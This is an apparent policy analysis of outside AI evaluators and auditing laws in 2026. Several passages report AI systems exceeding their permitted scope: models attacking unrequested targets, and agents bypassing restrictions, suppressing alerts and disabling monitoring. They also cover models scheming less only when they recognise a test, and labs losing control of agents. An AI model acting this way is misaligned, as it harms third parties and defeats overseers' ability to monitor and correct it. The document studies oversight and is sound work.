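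METR spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then. If METR is right, Anthropic's most demanding precautions were due earlier than the company believed.

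METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez. It ruled out greater computing power as the explanation. It also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, any of which might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

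Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and take new steps on safety and security.

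Amodei announced the training delay later in November, weeks after METR's findings became public. He had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still working, and McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the assessment because it already expected progress to accelerate. Anthropic's leaders may have learned from METR's findings, or the findings may have confirmed what they already believed. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the date it decided on the delay and the evidence its leaders had at the time.

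### Findings without a known response, and decisions without an evaluator

On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The institute ran the model in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

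OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September. It had already decided to restrict the model's full cyber abilities to a small group, after its own assessment placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. No public evidence connects that decision, or any later one, to AISI's finding. AISI tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known the result before launch and adjusted its safeguards in response. It may equally have decided that the classifiers made the result irrelevant to ordinary users.

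On the day AISI published, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying the story, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Abandoning a planned release is among the most expensive safety measures a developer can take, and in this case OpenAI's own staff supplied the evidence.

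This counts against the view that only outsiders can make a developer act on bad news, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders are unnecessary. By late September, OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face attack, the investigation and a further incident in which an agent bypassed internet restrictions. Its testers therefore knew exactly which fault to look for, and its executives knew how bad another escape would look. The same internal result might have had less effect a year earlier. OpenAI hasn't published the tests, so outsiders can't tell how bad the results were or whether OpenAI would have put a slightly better model on sale.

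Outside partners can also do harm. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. It ran the tests with Irregular, an outside firm that specialises in testing AI's hacking abilities. The testers had misconfigured the environments, so models that were supposed to attack imaginary companies could reach real ones. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

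A partnership can make such mistakes more likely because each side may assume that the other has checked that the test is isolated. A realistic network and a capable model with few safeguards give the most informative results, but they also lead to the most damage if somebody leaves a connection open. Testing inside one company carries the same risk, as OpenAI's agents showed, but a second organisation adds another set of systems and another handover.

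Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, but it shows how an evaluator's own failure can reduce scrutiny of the developer, since fewer outsiders examined Claude's hacking abilities for a time.

### Why these cases don't give an average effect

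For each case, the table shows the furthest outcome that public evidence supports and a judgment about whether the developer would have acted without the evaluator.

| Case | Furthest outcome | Likely without the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Practice changed | Yes, for most measures |
| Apollo on early Claude Opus 4 | Version withheld and model retrained | Very likely |
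| US institute on ChatGPT Agent | Fixed | Yes, but probably later |
| UK institute on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Some weaknesses fixed | Partly |
| METR on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Acknowledged | Unclear |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic | Acknowledged; a delay followed | Unclear |
| UK institute on GPT-6 Astra | Found | No known response |
| OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved | No outside evaluator credited |
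| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | External tests halted | No; the tests caused the problem |

The share of successes in this table is not a reliable success rate, because developers and evaluators decide which cases become public, and a developer has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it left alone. Suppose evaluators find one serious problem in each of 40 models, and developers fix 10 of the problems. If the public hears about nine of the fixed problems and six of the others, the apparent success rate is 60%, when the true rate is 25%. The table could also omit successes, since a developer may fix a dangerous flaw without disclosing it.

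These cases also lack a comparison group. Nobody knows how many flaws OpenAI would have fixed in a similar product that no institute had tested. Comparing evaluated models with unevaluated ones wouldn't settle this, because developers tend to seek outside testing for their most capable models, which could have more incidents even if the testing helped.

When METR and Redwood started work, OpenAI was already under pressure from an angry victim (Hugging Face), intense press coverage and a product launch that its own staff considered risky. Any of these, or California's lawsuit, which followed in November, could also have led to stricter monitoring. An evaluator's report can itself add to such pressure. NPR found, for example, that METR's report on Anthropic had added to concern in the field about AI that builds more powerful AI. Influence of this kind on a developer would be indirect and even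 harder to measure.

Finally, a developer may believe it has fixed a problem when it hasn't. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that training intended to stop models from scheming cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and repeating the original test wouldn't reveal this.

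The embedded pilots add little to this evidence so far. As of early December 2026, none of the four pilots OpenAI announced in November appears to have published findings, nor does METR's embedded team at Anthropic or Accenture's subsidiary Faculty. McCandlish described METR's study of automated research as separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators and said it began well before them. The closest thing to a result is the summer trial review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood found flaws.

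### A study that could measure the effect

A good study would compare areas of safety work on the same model. Before each release, the developer and researchers could divide that work into eight areas, such as resistance to hijacking, safeguards against biological misuse, and honesty about mistakes. The researchers would randomly choose four for outside evaluators to examine. The developer's own staff would test all eight as usual.

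After the developer made its final changes, a second outside team would test every area of the model without knowing which ones evaluators had already tested. If serious faults remained in 30% of the evaluated areas and 50% of the others, the evaluators probably caused the difference. The second team would need new tests, because a developer could have trained the model to pass the old ones. It would also need records of ordinary use, with private information removed, to check whether the model behaved better only when it recognised a test.

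The researchers would need about 93 areas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would require roughly 24 releases with eight areas each, which three developers would supply in two years if each released four major models a year. The researchers would need more releases if they accounted for areas of the same model tending to share strengths and weaknesses.

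This comparison couldn't detect whether evaluators delay releases, because a delay affects all eight areas at once. To detect delays, the developer could give a neutral body a sealed statement before the evaluators report. The statement would list the planned release date, the faults the developer already knew about and the fixes it intended to make. After the release, the neutral body would open the statement and compare it with what happened. If OpenAI had deposited such a statement on 29 July 2026, readers could now tell which of its August measures it had planned before METR and Redwood arrived.

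A developer might cheat by moving its best safety staff to the areas with evaluators. Those areas would improve at the expense of the others, and the study would overstate the benefit. The researchers could check for this by recording how many hours the company's staff spent on each area. The study would understate the benefit if work in the areas with evaluators also improved the others, for example if a fix for hijacking also made the model more honest.

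Developers and evaluators may think it wrong to leave some areas without an outside check. The study could exempt any area where a failure might kill people and have evaluators examine it every time. For the rest, evaluators already have too few people to examine everything, so somebody has to choose what they leave out. The researchers would also have to publish the results for every release, including those where the evaluators found nothing or the developer ignored them.

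## What laws and public pressure add to voluntary evaluation

The published terms for embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access and some freedom to publish, but they don't require either company to act on a finding. Suppose METR finds that a new model often tampers with its tests and that the company's monitors miss it. Fixing this would delay the release by a month. The company's leaders may decide to wait because the finding frightens them. If it doesn't, somebody else has to make releasing the unfixed model worse for the company than fixing it.

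### What can make a developer act

Publicity is the quickest form of pressure. When METR publishes a finding and journalists report it, the company has to explain itself to its own staff as well as the public. This works only if METR can publish enough detail for outsiders to believe the finding.

Customers and investors can then take their money elsewhere. But while a bank would avoid a model that hides its mistakes, it has less reason to worry about one that could help a stranger build a weapon, because others would bear most of the harm. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, and they can sue if the company misled them about a risk it knew of. A critical report from an evaluator would make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know.

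Victims or a state government can usually sue only after something has gone wrong, but the threat of liability gives a company that expects to lose such a case a reason to be careful beforehand. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but it needs legal authority, a budget, and staff who understand evaluators' findings.

The arrangements in place in 2026 rely mainly on publicity. Developers' right to redact the published reports weakens that publicity, and customers and investors depend on the same reports. The American state laws passed so far mostly require disclosure or audits and let the company decide whether to release a model.

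### What happened when researchers named companies

The best-known evidence on publicity concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For their 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three did worst on women with darker skin, and Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies in the audit.

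*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
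| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. In 2018, the two unnamed companies had error rates close to those the named companies had started with.

The comparison covers only five companies, the ones named were not chosen at random, and there are no 2017 results to show whether Amazon and Kairos had also improved. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers would use, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. Still, their improvements were large and fast, and being named is the most obvious explanation for at least part of them.

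Several conditions helped. Anyone with a customer account could run the test, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission to repeat it. Every company took the same test, and a newspaper reader could understand the result. The companies also knew roughly how to fix the fault, for example by training on a wider range of faces.

Embedded evaluation has few of these advantages. OpenAI's four evaluators are studying different questions, and none of their results will be directly comparable with METR's at Anthropic. Outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model. Embarrassment also wouldn't help a developer work out how to stop a model from deceiving people. Evaluators could make publicity more effective by agreeing on a few tests, running them on every developer's models, and publishing the results side by side.

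### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not on the list.

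The signatories committed to four layers of control. First, the company has internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including measures to keep them from hacking. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, the company works "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

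The fourth layer addresses a weakness in earlier arrangements. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders handling those signs did not understand them. A board committee that hears directly from an evaluator has a better chance of noticing such signs. However, the committee is still part of the company, and its members have a duty to the company's interests.

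The accord leaves out most of what is needed to check the promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The quoted promises give no deadline for the first assessment and don't require the company to publish it. The phrase "as intended" also lets each company set its own standard, since an evaluator could find that a weak monitor was working as its designers intended.

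Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that never hired an evaluator would break its word, but a court could not directly punish it for doing so. However, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

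### What the laws require

Illinois has gone furthest among American states in regulating AI safety. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it was the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, and that it also requires an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

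Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has such a duty, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as the difference between making developers disclose how they manage risk and having someone else verify it.

California then passed two laws about evaluators. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. In the European Union, a company can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The table compares what each requires.

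| Law, code or bill | Outside evaluation | Independence | Access | Reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | No operational or management dependence on the company; fees at market rates, never tied to results | No right of access | Evaluators report yearly to the state on their methods and on changes in governance or funding | Law since 9 September 2026; state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
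| California AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit, but auditors of compliance with state law must register | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence; no job talks with the client during the audit | No right of access in the official summary | Signed report to the audited company | Law since 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large developers | Auditor must be an independent third party | Law sets access rules | Law sets rules for reporting and publishing results | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
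| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | No rules for auditors | No right of access | Developers disclose safety practices and report serious incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories promise outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | "Appropriate", without a precise definition | Developers report to the EU's AI Office | In use; voluntary, but linked to binding duties under the AI Act |
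| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the largest | No financial interest between auditor and developer; verifiers independent of the AI industry | Everything reasonably necessary, including staff and unredacted records | Redacted reports to the public; verifiers' full reports to the government | Proposed; referred to House committees |

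Some of the details about Illinois come from a bill summary, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which mentions rules on access, record-keeping and publication. If the law works as planned, Illinois will be the first American state where a developer can't refuse an audit. That won't happen for another year, and the first audit reports will come after that.

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire a designated evaluator or undergo an audit. A company might volunteer to help its reputation or to prepare for a lawsuit, since the law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early draft would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. That would have made certification far more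 attractive, and a lenient certifier extremely valuable to developers.

Under AB 1405, members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can remove that auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept one while taking part in the audit.

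AB 1405 prohibits an audit by anyone with a business relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their objectivity, and Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like an obvious example. But the rule only covers audits for compliance with state law, so it may not apply if Accenture's staff red-team Claude for Anthropic without judging whether Anthropic has met a legal duty.

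The European code has more legal weight than the White House accord, although companies can choose not to sign it. The AI Act itself is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The code lets developers skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

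### A duty that employers could interpret for themselves

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Each year an independent auditor must test the software for racial and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. Researchers have studied the outcome of the law.

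The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If a recruiter glances at a score before choosing whom to interview, the employer can argue that the recruiter made the decision.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no audit might have no such software, have decided that its software was exempt, or be ignoring the rules. They called this "null compliance".

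The few audits that employers published looked good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most. If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

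The city's enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The FRONTIER Act leaves developers less room to exempt themselves. It covers "large" developers, which have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and adds duties for "very large" ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. A company can dispute its accounts, but it can't exempt itself as easily as an employer can by saying that a recruiter made the final decision. Anthropic's revenue and expenses since the start of 2025 probably make it a "very large" developer.

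Developers would still have some discretion under the FRONTIER Act, because its yearly audit checks whether they have followed safety frameworks they wrote themselves. If a framework requires a sabotage test before staff use any new model, an auditor can find that the company skipped one, but a company whose framework requires testing "where appropriate" can skip the test and still pass. The bill tries to limit this discretion by having the government set minimum requirements. The White House accord has no such minimum, and it also lets each signatory choose its own evaluator.

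### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The most important feature of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is a route from an evaluator's finding to a government decision. Each very large developer would hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the government's copy.

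The developer would have 14 days to write a plan for responding to the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the government. Officials could order another assessment to see whether the fixes had worked. This would produce the dated record of findings, plans and responses that outsiders lacked after the Hugging Face attack.

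If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A developer could challenge the order in court.

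These orders would probably influence developers more than the fines would. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. At its run rate at the end of October, Anthropic earns about $222 million in revenue a day, so the fine would take less than half a percent of that. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or about 4.5% of daily revenue, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

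Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so a verifier might expect to lose the work after a harsh report. But it could also lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. However, the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of the threats that DeFond and colleagues thought kept financial auditors honest.

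The standard is loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about the benefits of a model that might speed up medical research but might also escape control. A verifier who wanted to please a developer could reach the answer the developer wanted without stating anything false.

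The timing also depends on the government, because verifiers' assessments would become compulsory a year after the Department of Commerce licensed the first organisation able to do them. If the department never issued a licence, that duty would never begin, though the simpler yearly audits would. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers, and the sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Developers could therefore escape the Illinois audit before the first one took place, then wait for a federal system that was slow to start.

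For now these problems are hypothetical. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced and referred to House committees on 23 July, and lists no further action as of September. At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing federal legislation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's suit and the federal inquiry

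California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the same day the company announced its four evaluation pilots. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

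Bonta claims that this conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. He also accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

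California's 31-page complaint against OpenAI covers more than the Hugging Face attack. Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes.

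OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. Much of California's suit is about whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, but the company's agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover that question. An outside evaluation can therefore help a developer defend itself even if the evaluators never examined the point in dispute.

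A court can demand evidence that an embedded evaluator can only request. Apollo Research can't read OpenAI's internal messages, but a judge could order the company to hand over the relevant ones. That takes time, and companies resist. Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The suit could establish facts that no evaluator has had the access to check, though perhaps years after the models are out of use.

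Suits like this could also make developers less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that it's safer to write less down and give evaluators less to find. Courts can counteract this by treating concealment more harshly than disclosure, and legislators can require such disclosures.

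The federal inquiry is at a much earlier stage. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. No charge against any of the companies appears to have followed.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which could give voluntary promises some force. If a developer advertised that independent evaluators had employee-level access and then kept them out of most of its systems, the FTC might argue that the developer had misled customers. The agency would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, and a vague promise would be hard to prove false.

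### The case against mandatory audits

Cost is the simplest objection. An auditor needs skilled staff, computing time and help from the developer's engineers, who could otherwise be working on safety. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would also cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

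Developers of this size can afford an audit. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold would spend about $333 million a year on AI development, so even a $10 million audit would cost it 3% of that. At the upper threshold, the share would be 0.3%. The cost objection would be much stronger if legislators applied the same duty to small companies. Large developers might welcome such a rule, because it would burden their smaller competitors more. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI has already endorsed compulsory outside reviews.

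Critics also say that AI auditing methods aren't ready. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to the hearing record at Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who spoke in favour of the bill at the same hearing, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". His comparison doesn't fully answer Bennett's objection, because evaluators still disagree about how to measure deception, whereas accountants have had generations to agree on their methods.

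Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed a market of licensed evaluators, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods, instead of writing one test into law. Fathom has campaigned for this model and is hardly neutral, but the approach avoids making developers pass an obsolete test. The disadvantage is that a developer could choose whichever verifier had the easiest method.

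Some useful audits don't depend on new science. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether anyone with authority read an alert, and whether the company fixed a known fault before a release. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. If a law required developers to keep a dated log of every safety test, an auditor could quickly determine whether a team had skipped one.

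Such checks are also the easiest to turn into box-ticking. A company can run every promised test, file every form and still release a dangerous model because its tests were poor. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having evaluators judge whether safeguards are adequate as well as whether they exist. The methods for judging adequacy are immature, however, so legislators have to accept some box-ticking and some unreliable judgments. With the proposed assurance levels, readers could at least see which kind of audit a company had passed.

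Finally, a legal duty to hire an auditor could give a great deal of business to very few organisations. Four firms audit nearly all of America's largest listed companies. There were five until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and regulators have since had to worry that punishing another firm severely would leave companies with too little choice. AI auditing could have this problem from the start. If only two organisations could competently examine a frontier developer, the government would hesitate to revoke either one's licence, and the threat of revocation would be a much weaker deterrent.

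Strict independence rules would further shrink the supply of evaluators. Accenture would struggle to prove its independence from the AI industry because it sells several developers' products, and METR is small. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract to specialists, so a small group such as SecureBio could do the biology part of an assessment without managing the whole. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain.
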